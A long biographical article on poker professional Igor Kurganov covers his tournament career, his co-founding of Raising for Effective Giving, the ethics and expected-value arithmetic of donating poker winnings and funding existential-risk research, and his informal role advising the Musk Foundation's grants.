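# Igor Kurganov on effective giving and AI risk

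## From professional poker to Raising for Effective Giving

Igor Kurganov is a Russian-born German poker professional who in 2014 co-founded Raising for Effective Giving (REG), a charity fundraiser where poker players pledge part of their income to selected charities. He later helped Elon Musk with charitable grants, and he occasionally co-hosts Win-Win, a podcast that regularly covers artificial intelligence. His views are of interest because he applied a gambler's way of weighing odds to philanthropy and then to AI risk, and because he worked for a time on the giving of one of the world's richest people.

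### Poker career

Kurganov's tournament record begins in 2010, when he finished 119th at the PokerStars Caribbean Adventure and won $20,000. A year later he came second at a European Poker Tour stop in Madrid, his first six-figure prize. His first major title came in April 2012, when he won $1,425,874 in the high roller event at the tour's Grand Final in Monte Carlo. A high roller has a far larger entry fee than the main event, in this case €25,000. In 2013 he and four friends, all young Germans, won a combined $14 million in live tournaments, at least $1 million each, according to Card Player's *Q&A With Poker Super High Roller Extraordinaire Philipp Gruissem*. Gruissem, who won the most of the five that year, later co-founded REG with Kurganov.

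In 2017 Kurganov and the British professional Liv Boeree won the tag team event at the World Series of Poker, in which partners take turns playing the same chips. The prize was $273,964, and Kurganov received his only World Series bracelet, the trophy for winning an event. The same year he beat 85 other entrants in a Barcelona high roller with a first prize of $1,275,071. By 2020 his live winnings exceeded $18.5 million. Entry fees are not subtracted from that total and came to $57,607 for the Barcelona event alone, so his profit was smaller by an unknown amount. He was also one of the online poker company PokerStars' sponsored players, known as Team PokerStars, until November 2019.

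### Expected value, at the table and in giving

Poker players judge a decision by its expected value (EV), the average result of a choice, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the pot holds $100 and an opponent bets another $50. Calling costs $50 and wins $150 if the caller's hand turns out best. If the caller thinks that will happen 30% of the time, then

EV = 0.30 × $150 − 0.70 × $50 = $45 − $35 = +$10

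The caller should call even though they will lose this hand 70% of the time, because the call earns $10 on average over many such hands. At a 25% chance of winning, the EV is zero, and below that the caller should fold. Players describe a choice with a positive average return as "+EV".

Kurganov explained a larger version of the same calculation to Tapscott in *Final Table Takedown*, an interview about the Barcelona win. With two players left, each was sure of at least second prize, so only the gap between first and second was at stake. He multiplied that gap by each player's share of the chips in play, which valued his chips at about €220,000 and his opponent's at about €105,000. This calculation leaves out any difference in skill. Kurganov thought he had the edge one against one and wanted to play on, while his opponent wanted a deal. They agreed to divide half of the money by chip count,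 with a premium for Kurganov, and play for the rest.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money or time can do the most good. Its adherents apply much the same arithmetic to donations. Within a month of REG's launch, its co-founders described well-chosen gifts as "+EV" in a reply to the poker player Dan Colman that appears in GBS Schweiz's *Helping people through poker* (2014). Two other terms recur in Kurganov's case. Cause prioritization means comparing problems, such as global health and AI risk, to decide which should get the next dollar. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

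Estimates are much less reliable for existential risk than for poker or malaria. A poker player can calculate the odds of completing a flush from the number of cards left in the deck, and health researchers can count deaths with and without bed nets. There is no comparable record for human extinction, so a donor has to estimate both how likely it is and how much a gift would change that likelihood.

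### The founding, July 2014

The idea behind REG came from Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher who was urging people in rich countries to give to the charities that do the most to reduce suffering. As Goldstein (2014) reported for NPR in *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities*, this meant ranking charities, which many people found cold. Some Swiss newspapers argued that all altruistic efforts deserved equal praise. Mannino went looking for people who had money and were comfortable with rankings.

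Boeree and some fellow professionals had meanwhile begun to ask one another at tournaments what they were contributing to the world. Mutual friends put her in touch with Mannino, who persuaded her over dinner in Switzerland. Gruissem had made his own commitment to charity after his 2013 season. It is less clear what first drew Kurganov in, since Goldstein's account focuses on Boeree and Mannino. REG launched in Las Vegas on 3 July 2014, during the World Series of Poker.

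All accounts of REG's founders include Boeree, Kurganov and Gruissem, but they differ on the fourth. Some add the Effective Altruism Foundation, a family of non-profit organisations with roots in Switzerland and Germany, and the foundation itself writes "We founded Raising for Effective Giving (REG) in 2014". *Raising for Effective Giving*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, instead names Stefan Huber, citing REG's own team page. Tapscott lists the same four people. The two versions are easy to reconcile, since four individuals founded REG and the foundation was the organisation behind them. The foundation's staff elsewhere also call Boeree and Kurganov co-founders.

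### How REG worked

Members pledged at least 2% of their income. According to Goldstein, the players who wore REG's patch on their sleeves had promised at least 2% of their winnings, which come irregularly in tournament poker. Boeree told him in December 2014 that since the launch she had not won anything she could give away.

REG recruited poker players partly because they were used to thinking in probabilities and partly because the prizes were large. The patches also brought publicity. ESPN televised the nine-player final table of the 2014 World Series of Poker main event, which included two REG members, Martin Jacobson and Jorryt van Hoof. Jacobson won the title and $10 million, then gave $250,000 through REG, which was 2.5% of the prize and a little above the minimum pledge.

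REG looked at cost-effectiveness when choosing charities, and one main test was how much money a charity needs to save one life. Groups that hand out malaria bed nets or deworming medicine did well on this test, and the largest and best-known charities did not make the list. Boeree defended the method to Goldstein by arguing that mathematics applies to lives as it does to everything else.

However, REG cannot have chosen charities only by cost per life saved, because it also supported animal charities and research on future technology, for which no such figure exists. To choose those, it had to judge causes before comparing charities within them. The table lists REG's recipients by cause, with the Effective Altruism Foundation's totals for each.

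| Cause | Recipients | Raised through REG |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty and health | Against Malaria Foundation; Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (deworming); GiveDirectly (cash transfers); GiveWell (charity evaluation) | over $6 million |
| Animal welfare | The Humane League; Mercy For Animals; Great Ape Project; Nonhuman Rights Project | over $3 million |
| Risks from emerging technologies | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk; Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied existential risk | over $3.5 million |
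| Reasoning skills | Center for Applied Rationality | no separate figure |

About a quarter of the money went to work on emerging technologies, at a time when few donors supported work on AI risk. MIRI was among the recipients from REG's first weeks. In late 2015 a player known as Ferruell offered to match, dollar for dollar, donations made to MIRI through REG's website, according to an announcement in the discussion of *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser*. In 2017 PokerStars gave about $230,000 to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under an agreement with REG, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017*. Kurganov was a PokerStars-sponsored player at the time and has said that existential risk research particularly interests him, but the foundation describes the agreement as between REG and the company and does not attribute any role in it to him.

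### What REG raised, and how it counted

REG had 87 members in November 2014. By July 2020 it had raised over $14 million. The Effective Altruism Foundation says REG advised more than 500 donors and spent a little over $500,000, raising about $29 for every dollar spent.

The foundation also says that the $14 million "would not have been donated otherwise". This is a much stronger claim than having handled the money, and its staff did try to justify it. In *Review of Fundraising Activities of EAF in 2018*, Torges (2019) explained the calculation for REG's biggest campaign of that year, a December matching drive called Double Up Drive. Donors gave $5,437,174 in total. Half came from the people who provided the matching funds, and Torges attributed all of that half to REG because those donors had learned about effective altruism through REG. For gifts of $10,000 or more in the other half, he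 looked at each donor's history and asked the donor and the charity what would have happened without the drive. Where he had no information, he credited the drive with only 10%. The average was 15%, which he then applied to the smaller gifts. In total, he attributed $3,251,377 to REG, or 60% of the money given.

Most of that figure depends on the first step. A wealthy player who learned about these ideas through REG might have learned about them a year later through someone else, and Torges made no deduction for this. He acknowledged this omission but thought it minor because REG dominated charitable giving in the poker world. He also noted that REG's count missed anyone who gave to its recommended charities without contacting it, which would make the figure too low.

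Torges estimated that the foundation's two fundraising projects together brought in $5.5 million in extra donations in 2018. Subtracting his estimate for a separate tax-deduction service leaves about $5.2 million for REG, more than a third of everything it had raised by mid-2020. REG's ratio of money raised to money spent is less favourable if spending includes the donations its staff could have made from well-paid jobs. Torges valued these at $150,000, on top of REG's 2018 expenses of $68,505.

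### Kurganov's part in REG

REG had paid staff from early on. Ruairi Donnelly was its executive director in 2015, when it had four paid employees, according to a commenter on *More on REG's Room for More Funding* (Dickens, 2015), an outside assessment for prospective donors. By 2018 a handful of people at the foundation had taken over the work, and Torges thanks them by name. Kurganov is not among them, and neither Dickens nor Torges describes him as staff.

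His documented roles were founder, donor and public face. He and Boeree donated about $137,000, half of their 2017 tag team prize. He talked about REG in the poker press, and Tapscott reports that he was prouder of founding it than of anything he had won. Dickens writes that in 2015 the founders were still helping to decide which other professions REG should approach, but does not specify Kurganov's own part in this.

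Kurganov's larger contribution may have been informal recruiting. An employee named Tobias told Dickens that about 70% of high-earning players had heard of REG, but that personal contact persuaded them to join. As a regular in the highest-stakes events, Kurganov was well placed to make that contact. It is unknown how many donors he brought in, and the $14 million is a result for the whole organisation.

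### From expansion to closure

In 2015 REG planned to expand beyond poker into daily fantasy sports, video gaming, tennis and finance. Dickens expected fantasy sports players to respond about as well as poker players had. A commenter disagreed, arguing that top poker players are minor celebrities who care about their image and know one another, while successful fantasy sports players tend to work alone and out of sight. Expansion did prove difficult, though not necessarily for that reason. In 2017 the Effective Altruism Foundation concluded that the poker model was hard to apply elsewhere, and it counted taking months too long to realize this among its mistakes.

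Poker continued to bring in donations. REG raised just over $1 million in 2017 before its year-end matching campaign had finished, and Ben Pollak, who came third in that year's World Series main event, gave $105,000. But in 2018 the staff largely stopped looking for new donors and concentrated on existing ones. In December 2019, Vollmer (2019) announced in *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020* that the foundation would maintain REG without expanding it. He wrote that growth was difficult and that raising money for other charities did not directly serve the foundation's main priority, which by then was research on how advanced AI might cause suffering on a vast scale.

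The Effective Altruism Foundation has since closed, describing itself as "no longer active as of 2025". It directs supporters to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with a similar mission, and names no successor to REG. The EA Forum entry *Effective Altruism Foundation*, last edited in July 2026, mentions REG only in a list of the foundation's projects. Neither source gives a closing date for REG, but it has very probably stopped operating, since its parent has closed and there is no sign of recent fundraising.

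Double Up Drive has outlasted REG. *You Donate. They Match.* (The Life You Can Save, 2021) explains that the poker professional Dan Smith founded the drive in 2014 as a separate non-profit. But effective altruists sometimes treated it as REG's own. *EA Organization Updates* for December 2019, for example, credits "REG's DoubleUpDrive" with $3,421,524. Double Up Drive raised another $1,153,848 in 2025 and puts its total since 2014 at $29.9 million. Part of that total is also counted in REG's $14 million, so the two figures cannot be added.

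## The 2014 argument that poker winnings can do more good than harm

On 1 July 2014, two days before REG's launch, the poker professional Dan Colman won about $15 million in the Big One for One Drop, a Las Vegas tournament that charged a $1 million entry fee and raised money for clean drinking water. He declined almost all interviews. Card Player reported that his one exception was a short television appearance in which he talked only about the charity, and that he later explained himself on a poker forum.

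Colman complained that professionals depend on chance, which causes stress and unhealthy habits, and said he would never recommend the career to anyone. He also objected that amateurs lose far more than the winners win, and that much of it is money "they cant afford to lose". He admitted he felt conflicted about profiting from such a game.

REG's founders replied on 25 July in *Helping people through poker*, published first on REG's website and then on the website of the Swiss organisation GBS Schweiz. The reply is the most substantial written argument under Kurganov's name, but it may not be his alone. GBS Schweiz filed it under his name, but it uses "we" throughout. The names are missing from the byline on the GBS Schweiz page, leaving only the German word for "and", so he may have had a credited co-author.

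### The founders' reply

The founders first argued that any career that allows someone to do millions of dollars' worth of good would probably be as stressful as poker. They added that many poker professionals would find it harder to win big elsewhere, so poker was probably the choice with the highest expected value for them. They gave no evidence about stress, and their point about earnings applies only to people who already win, whereas Colman was warning people who had yet to try poker.

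In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had already listed three ways a plan to earn money and give it away can go wrong. People may burn out, fail to get the lucrative job, or absorb their colleagues' values and keep the money. One of his remedies was to announce the plan publicly so that abandoning it would be embarrassing. REG's pledge had that effect, but it did not address the risk that a player would never win.

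The founders said they "completely agree" with Colman about the losers, but argued that every career harms someone. A charity that buys office computers supports factories with terrible working conditions, and its greenhouse gas emissions add to climate change. Nobody concludes from this that the charity is bad for the world, so in their view the test is whether a person's actions help more people than they harm.

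They thought that poker combined with effective donations passed this test for two reasons. If you do not win, someone else will, and that person will probably give less away. And donations to cheap health programmes in poor countries help far more people than a professional harms at the table.

Finally, they argued that a champion who thinks poker does harm should accept every interview, describe the harm, donate, and encourage others to donate, rather than stay silent. They ended with "Forget self, gain wealth!", their own version of the motto Colman had attacked, "gain wealth, forget all but self".

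### The calculation

The argument amounts to a simple formula:

Net effect = good done by the donation − harm that would not have happened without you

For the first term, the founders gave a figure of $500 to protect 1,000 children from parasitic worms for a year, or 50 cents per child. Suppose a player wins as much as Kurganov did in Monte Carlo in 2012 and gives REG's minimum of 2%:

0.02 × $1,425,874 ≈ $28,500

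$28,500 ÷ $0.50 = 57,000 child-years of treatment

This is only an illustration, since Kurganov won that prize two years before REG existed. It also treats the whole prize as profit, although players must deduct entry fees, travel, tax and the shares they sell to backers, according to ON360. Daniel Negreanu, whom Colman beat in the One Drop final, estimated in 2025 that entry fees for a full schedule of elite tournaments total over $12 million. Neither he nor Colman had paid the full $1 million One Drop entry fee himself, according to the blog post *Dan Colman 15 million One Drop victory* (2014). If backers were entitled to half the prize in the example, 2% of the remainder would pay for 28,500 child-years, before deducting tax and the cost of other tournaments.

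### How much good deworming does

The founders' price was about right for their example, Deworm the World. Evidence Action, the charity that runs it, still reports an average cost below 50 cents per treatment in *Giving Multiplier × Deworm the World*. But because the drugs are cheap and fairly safe, these programmes treat everyone in a group without testing them first, so some treated children don't have worms. In Kenya, the share of people with soil-transmitted worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell (2025). At the earlier rate, 57,000 treatments would reach about 18,000 infected children, compared with about 3,400 at the later rate, although continued treatment may also stop infections from returning.

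The founders also wrote that deworming "demonstrably" raises later earnings, which was too strong. A trial in Kenya found an increase of about 10%, but *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* explains that GiveWell considered an effect of around 1% plausible before looking at the trial, and that the result raised its best guess only to 1.4%. Even at 1.4%, deworming can be a good use of money because it costs little and GiveWell assumes that the benefit lasts for 40 years of working life.

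GiveWell's recommendation of deworming has weakened since 2014. Deworm the World was among its top-rated charities from 2013 to 2022, according to Giving What We Can's *Evidence Action*. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported that GiveWell then began to require a high likelihood of significant impact from its top charities, where previously a smaller chance of an enormous impact could be enough. A GiveWell officer said in a statement published by Evidence Action that GiveWell's opinion of deworming's cost-effectiveness had not changed.

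By 2025 GiveWell no longer considered deworming a high priority. It decided to stop funding the programmes in Kenya and Pakistan but to continue in four Nigerian states, where it had previously estimated that deworming does 11 to 15 times as much good per dollar as giving cash. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) gives a best guess that its past grants in India were 8 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, with a range from 2 to 16, and concludes that GiveWell would make the grants again.

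In a review of the evidence for the research group SoGive, Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues estimated that deworming was 6 to 10 times as valuable as cash transfers. GiveWell's estimate then was 12 to 19 times. The SoGive estimate was lower mainly because some dewormed children may grow up to earn more at the expense of other workers. Colman made a similar objection to poker, that the winners' gains are other people's losses. Even at the lowest of these estimates, deworming is much more valuable than cash transfers, so the founders' example still holds, though less strongly.

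The founders wrote that about ten million children die each year as a result of extreme poverty, but this figure was out of date. The UN estimated that 6.3 million children under five died in 2013 from all causes, according to ReliefWeb's *Levels and Trends in Child Mortality* (2014). *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (You, Hug and colleagues, 2015) gives estimates of 9.8 million deaths for 2000 and 5.9 million for 2015, so the total for 2014 was probably about 6 million. By 2024 it had fallen to 4.9 million, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). The founders used their figure only to show that poker is not the world's most urgent problem, and six million deaths support that equally well. A bigger weakness is their remark that many of the people players could help would otherwise die. This is more true of malaria nets than of deworming, which GiveWell funds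 mainly because it may improve incomes and quality of life.

### Replaceability

Replaceability means that if you do not take a role or win a prize, someone else will, so your own effect is only the difference between the two cases. MacAskill used it to defend what he called morally controversial careers. In his example, an engineer named Sophie takes a job at a petrochemical company in order to donate her salary. More people want the job than can have it, so the company would emit as much carbon without her. Her donations therefore help some people without her work making anyone worse off.

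Poker fits this model less well than the founders assumed. Engineers compete for a fixed number of posts, but a tournament can usually accept another entrant. If a strong player stays home, someone else will win, but the harm will not necessarily be the same. If a professional who makes an average profit of $10,000 per tournament stayed home, and nobody equally good took the seat, the other players would be $10,000 better off in total. If other professionals collected $7,000 of that, the amateurs would keep $3,000. The professional would then be responsible for 30% of the harm that the profit seems to represent. That is much less than all of it, as the founders argued, but more than nothing. The true percentage is unknown and will vary from game to game.

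Replaceability alone would also excuse contract killing, because a hit man who turns down a job can be replaced too. MacAskill recognized this and excluded what he called reprehensible careers, including contract killing and drug dealing. He argued that there are stronger moral reasons against them, that few decent people could bring themselves to do such work, and that it would discredit the idea of earning to give. These limits come from outside the replaceability argument, so anyone who uses it to defend poker needs a separate reason to think poker is acceptable.

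80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had promoted earning to give, later called the argument a relatively weak reason to earn to give in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). Stronger reasons include that some people are unusually good at making money and that donors can move their money to whichever cause is most pressing. Both apply to successful poker players, and the founders had already used the first when discussing alternative careers.

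### Harm as a means, and consent

The founders' comparison with a charity that buys computers has a different weakness, which is that a poker player's profit consists of other people's losses. The charity does not need factory workers to suffer, and it would willingly buy the same computers from a factory that treated them better.

MacAskill's second defence of controversial careers covers harm that a person foresees but does not intend. He gives the example of a trader whose speculation on wheat hurts the global poor, although the trader only wants money to donate. A poker player can say something similar, since money won from a millionaire funds a donation as well as money won from someone in debt. On this view, the opponent's loss is a means to the donation, but the hardship it causes is a side effect. The defence is reasonable for a player who does not seek out vulnerable opponents but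 weaker for one who does, and professionals have a financial reason to look for weak players.

Consent provides a better defence. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, co-written by MacAskill and first published in 2017, uses poker as an example. Winning money from a friend is not wrong, because the friend agreed to play and knew the risk, but a friend with a poker addiction may be unable to give true consent. Kurganov's winnings are easier to defend than poker in general because a €25,000 entry fee keeps out most people who cannot afford to lose, although some entrants may have built up their money in smaller games. Colman was talking about the whole game, and his objection still holds for compulsive gamblers.

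### New players and publicity

The founders conceded that each additional professional makes poker a little more attractive to newcomers, some of whom will lose, but replied that successful players can also point out the game's dark sides. Neither they nor their critics offered measurements of either effect.

80,000 Hours expects this kind of influence to be strongest when someone does unusual work and has a public platform, as a poker champion does. Its tentative list of jobs that probably do too much harm, even for someone who donates, includes marketing for gambling. A sponsorship such as Kurganov's with PokerStars is close to marketing, though playing poker is not. The founders do not discuss sponsorship in their reply.

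Their advice to Colman has a related problem. Colman refused interviews because he did not want to promote poker, according to Negreanu's *My Two Cents on Daniel Colman "Controversy"* (2014), as cited by the founders. An interview with someone who has just won $15 million advertises the game to some extent, whatever the winner says about it, but his silence did not help the losers either. The professional Gavin Griffin took a similar view to the founders in Card Player's *Gavin Griffin Poker Questions Asked and Answered*, writing that a player with Colman's means who objects to inequality can easily find a way to act on it. Publicity may do more good than harm if it brings in enough donors, and REG's later fundraising suggests it brought in some.

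### How much a player has to give

The founders never asked what share of their winnings players must donate for the argument to work. Figures from 80,000 Hours allow a rough answer. The organization counts $1 given to a random American as one unit of good, and uses GiveWell's 2016 research to estimate that $1 given to the Against Malaria Foundation produces 80 units. If a losing player is about as well off as the average American, each dollar lost does roughly one unit of harm.

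| Share of profit donated | Good per $1 won | Good ÷ harm if none of the harm would have happened anyway | Good ÷ harm if 70% would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 units | 1.6 | about 5 |
| 50% | 40 units | 40 | about 133 |

At REG's 2% minimum, the good outweighs the harm by only a small margin. A dollar matters more to someone in debt, and if each dollar lost did two units of harm, a 2% donor would do more good than harm only if the replaceability argument held. A donor who gives half, as Kurganov and Boeree did with their tag team prize, has much more room for error. The table leaves out any enjoyment that losing players get from the game, as well as harm to newcomers and to players' families.

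80,000 Hours also wants the benefits to be much larger than the harm, and its rough rule is that benefits about 100 times larger can outweigh most moral objections. Below that ratio, a person should check whether the work uses harm as a means, whether the people harmed consent, and whether it exploits anyone. For a donor who gives 2%, the ratio is far below 100 even with a generous allowance for replaceability, so the case for poker at that level depends on the losers' consent.

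A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog goes further, arguing that some trades do more damage than any donation could repair. It quotes a Wall Street veteran who thought people in the mortgage securities business would have to give away more than they had ever made. This objection applies less to poker, because the direct harm is roughly proportional to the player's winnings, whereas a financial crisis can cost the public many times what any trader earned.

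80,000 Hours also warns that people tend to overestimate the benefits of a harmful job, especially when they profit from it themselves. This warning applies directly to the founders. Under the 2% pledge, players could keep up to 98% of their winnings. GiveWell now counts only about an eighth of the income gain found in the Kenyan deworming trial.

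## Existential risk and advising Elon Musk's foundation, 2015 to 2022

In a June 2017 interview with the poker site PokerStrategy, Kurganov expressed particular interest in supporting organisations that research existential risk. Deworming, which the founders relied on in their reply to Colman, has a known cost per child, but this research has no comparable figure. His interest does not imply that he thought such research should come before malaria nets, and he does not appear to have published his reasons for it.

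His other public appearances from these years add little. His tag team donation was meant for REG, according to Card Player's *Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov Win 2017 World Series of Poker* (2017), but REG supported several causes, so the gift does not show how he ranked them. He talked about philosophy on PokerGO's *Heads Up with Remko featuring Igor Kurganov* (2017), whose advertising mentioned no cause. The notes to his undated interview with the podcast The Truth About Alcohol link to a conversation with Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, though the host may have chosen the link.

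### Expected value and extinction

The usual argument for putting existential risk first uses the same arithmetic as a poker call. The numbers here are illustrative and not Kurganov's. Suppose a donor has $1 million and malaria nets save one life for every $5,000. The same money could instead fund research with a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing an extinction that would kill all 8 billion people alive.

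Nets: $1,000,000 ÷ $5,000 = 200 lives

Research: 8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 lives

The research has four times the expected value, although it will almost certainly save nobody. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future births, and the donor counts those people equally, the research's expected value rises to 10,800 lives.

The main objection is that the one-in-ten-million chance is a guess. At one in 40 million the two options are equal, and at one in 100 million the research would save only 80 lives in expectation. Nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart, and a donor who guesses wrong gets almost no feedback.

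Defenders of the argument usually reply that a donor cannot avoid guessing. Someone who chooses nets because they save more lives is in effect betting that the research has less than a one-in-40-million chance of success. Uncertainty does not reduce that chance to zero. If the donor thinks the research is equally likely to have a one-in-ten-million chance of success or none, the average is 400 lives saved, twice as many as the nets would save. This is a good reply to anyone who ignores existential risk because it is hard to measure. But it does not make the guess more accurate, and it leaves out the possibility that the research does harm, for example by speeding up a dangerous technology.

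David Thorstad, a philosopher interviewed on the podcast EA Critiques, argues that an existential catastrophe is much less likely than many effective altruists believe. He also sees a tension between expecting a high risk of extinction and expecting an enormous future. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average, so there would be far fewer future people to protect. A defender can answer that the risk is unusually high now and will later fall sharply, but that assumption also needs evidence. This second criticism applies only to the version that counts future generations, not to the 800-life estimate.

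A donor can support existential risk research without accepting the whole calculation, for instance because few others fund it. Kurganov later discussed criticisms of utilitarianism, the moral theory closest to this way of adding up lives, on Upstream's *The Legacy of Effective Altruism with Igor Kurganov* (2024). He may therefore not have ranked causes by this sum alone.

### Musk's $5.7 billion gift

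By 2021 Kurganov was advising Musk, who had far more money than all of REG's members combined. Musk and his brother Kimbal had started the Musk Foundation in 2001, and it was small for most of its history. Over ten days in November 2021, Musk gave away more than five million Tesla shares worth $5.7 billion. A regulatory filing disclosed the gift in February 2022 but did not name the recipient.

Musk had a financial reason to give that year because he was exercising stock options and expected to pay more than $11 billion in tax. Tax experts consulted for *Elon Musk Has a Giant Charity. Its Money Stays Close to Home*, a New York Times investigation by Fahrenthold and Mac, thought the gift could have saved him more than $2 billion. In the preceding weeks, he had offered to sell stock if the UN's World Food Programme could describe exactly how $6 billion would solve world hunger. The agency sent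 a plan, but he gave it nothing.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting scholar at Ohio State University, correctly suspected that the shares had gone to Musk's own foundation. Alexander (2022), in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, cited a tax filing showing that the foundation had received them and held $9.4 billion at the end of 2021.

### What Kurganov did for the foundation

Bloomberg (2022) reported in February that Musk had recently enlisted Kurganov to keep in contact with grantees and consider their proposals. Almost all the recipients of the foundation's recent large grants had dealt mainly with Kurganov. They included the city of Brownsville, Texas, and its school system, near SpaceX's launch site; the organisers of a carbon removal prize; and two Covid-19 researchers.

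Bloomberg also identified him as an adviser to the Forethought Foundation, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism that supported academic research on global priorities. Bloomberg gave no details of his work there. The role shows that his ties to effective altruism extended beyond poker fundraising while he was advising Musk.

Kurganov dealt with grantees, but that doesn't show he controlled the money. The foundation's tax filings list no staff and three directors: Musk, his wealth manager Jared Birchall, and Matilda Simon, an employee of Musk's family office. Fahrenthold and Mac describe Kurganov as a friend whom Musk made a liaison and who was never listed as an employee. He often questioned Brownsville officials about small details of projects the foundation was paying for. One of his few published remarks from the period, "'Cool white' strikes me as suboptimal," is about the lights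 on a Christmas display.

In July 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had wanted to give Kurganov a much larger role. Prater (2022) summarised the report for Fortune in *Elon Musk reportedly wanted to entrust his fortune*. According to that summary, Musk told Birchall that he wanted Kurganov to take over his $230 billion fortune and lead his charitable giving, and Birchall answered, "Elon, you can't." Prater also writes that Musk gave Kurganov a job at the foundation and pledged him more than $5 billion for charitable purposes. An informal position would be consistent with the tax filings, but a pledge alone would not have given Kurganov legal authority over the money.

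Kurganov never took control of the whole fortune, and he stopped advising Musk around the start of June 2022. Prater does not say whether the dispute with Birchall was the reason. She is wrong that Kurganov had no experience in philanthropy, since he had co-founded REG eight years earlier, but he had never run anything close to the size of Musk's foundation.

Very little of the $5.7 billion reached other charities while Kurganov was there. The foundation gave away about $160 million in 2021, less than 3% of the value of the shares, and about the same in 2022. US law requires foundations like Musk's to give away 5% of their assets each year. Musk's fell $41 million short in 2021 and $193 million short in 2022. So Kurganov could in practice have influenced hundreds of millions of dollars at most, whatever Musk had promised him.

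Kurganov did not return Bloomberg's calls and emails in 2022 or respond to The New York Times in 2024, but he has discussed the period on podcasts. An undated episode by the poker player Dan Cates, *From Poker Star to Making Maximum Impact and Battling A.I.*, includes an almost six-minute segment called "Working to Improve the World with Elon Musk". Kurganov was also a guest on TRIGGERnometry's *Will AI Destroy The World?* (2024), where the hosts said in their introduction that Musk asked him to "facilitate" giving away the $5.7 billion. Their word "facilitate" fits an adviser better than someone in charge.

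### Did effective altruism shape the grants?

According to the Journal's report, Kurganov and Musk talked late into the night about how Musk could apply effective altruism. The grants, however, show little sign of it. The table combines figures from Bloomberg, Alexander, and Fahrenthold and Mac.

| Recipient | Amount | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| XPRIZE Foundation | $112 million in 2021–22 | Prize for removing carbon dioxide, announced by Musk in 2021 |
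| St. Jude Children's Research Hospital | $55 million in 2021 | Completed a SpaceX customer's fundraising target |
| Schools in Cameron County, Texas | at least $18 million | Promised after a SpaceX rocket exploded nearby |
| University of Texas | $10 million | Research on population trends, a concern of Musk's |
| Khan Academy | $5 million | Online education |
| City of Brownsville | about $4.5 million by early 2024 | Part of a $10 million promise to improve its downtown |
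| Future of Life Institute | $4 million in 2021 | Works on risks from AI and biotechnology; Musk was already an adviser |

Several of these gifts began with a public promise by Musk. The SpaceX rocket exploded over Cameron County in March 2021, and 82 minutes later he announced $30 million for the county's schools and Brownsville's downtown. A few days earlier, the county's top elected official had told him that SpaceX should do more for the area. Musk pledged money to St. Jude when the customer's campaign was short of its goal, replying "Count me in for $50M". He does not appear to have compared causes before either decision, and St. Jude is not among the grantees Bloomberg linked to Kurganov.

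Alixandra Barasch, a marketing scholar at New York University who has studied effective altruism, told Bloomberg that Musk's giving did not yet show any turn towards the movement. She said murals in Brownsville "don't do that much good" by its standards, and the gifts to schools, Khan Academy and the carbon prize also lacked its usual focus. She added that his giving could grow a great deal if the movement did influence him. Benjamin Soskis, who studies philanthropy at the Urban Institute, saw "no discernible pattern" in the giving and called the meaning of Kurganov's hiring a mystery.

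Both scholars were judging only the gifts Musk had made public. The $4 million grant to the Future of Life Institute came to light ten months later. It is the best evidence that Kurganov influenced Musk's giving, because the institute works on two of effective altruists' top priorities. If Kurganov was responsible for the grant, it brought in roughly as much as REG had raised for work on emerging technologies, including its support for MIRI, in six years of fundraising among poker players to mid-2020.

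There is no evidence that he was, however. Musk's foundation had supported the institute before, and had given $10 million to OpenAI when it was still a non-profit. Musk might well have made the 2021 grant without Kurganov. If so, Kurganov had no effect on it, by the founders' replaceability argument. The grant was only 2.5% of that year's giving. Even after seeing the tax filing, Alexander found "few obvious signs" that effective altruism had affected Musk's philanthropy.

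Musk's view of charity may have limited what any adviser could achieve. He maintains that companies such as Tesla and SpaceX are themselves philanthropy (Fortune, 2024). A donor who believes this has little reason to give large sums to outside charities, however highly an adviser ranks them. Kurganov may still have made Musk's smaller donations more effective by turning down weak proposals or improving funded projects. Tax filings would not show this because they list only the grants a foundation makes.

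### The foundation's giving since 2022

Fahrenthold and Mac reported that about half of the foundation's donations in 2021 and 2022 had some link to Musk, his employees or his businesses. They also reported a $100 million gift to a new Texas charity called The Foundation, which Birchall runs with two leaders of Musk's accounting firm. The charity planned to open schools and eventually a university.

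The Musk Foundation missed the 5% minimum again in 2023. In 2024 it gave away $474 million, more than in any earlier year, but $370 million of that went to The Foundation, leaving $104 million for other recipients. The Musk Foundation held more than $14 billion at the end of that year.

As of October 2026 there were no public filings for grants made in 2025 or later, but two local cases are known. In December 2025 the foundation gave $1.85 million to the police in Southaven, Mississippi, where Musk's AI company xAI was pursuing a data centre. In early 2026 the school board in Memphis, where xAI already operates data centres, considered an offer worth about $6 million, mostly for building repairs.

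The share going to organisations close to Musk was larger in 2024 than when Kurganov was the main contact for grantees. His departure may have contributed, but so may the pressure to meet the 5% minimum, which is much easier to do with a single large transfer to a related charity.

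## AI and game theory on the Win-Win podcast, 2024 to 2026

Since he stopped advising Musk in 2022, Kurganov has discussed AI in public mainly on podcasts, most often on *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, where he is an occasional co-host. Boeree hosts the show, whose slogan is "Don't hate the players, change the game!" She presents it as a search for solutions to humanity's biggest problems through game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

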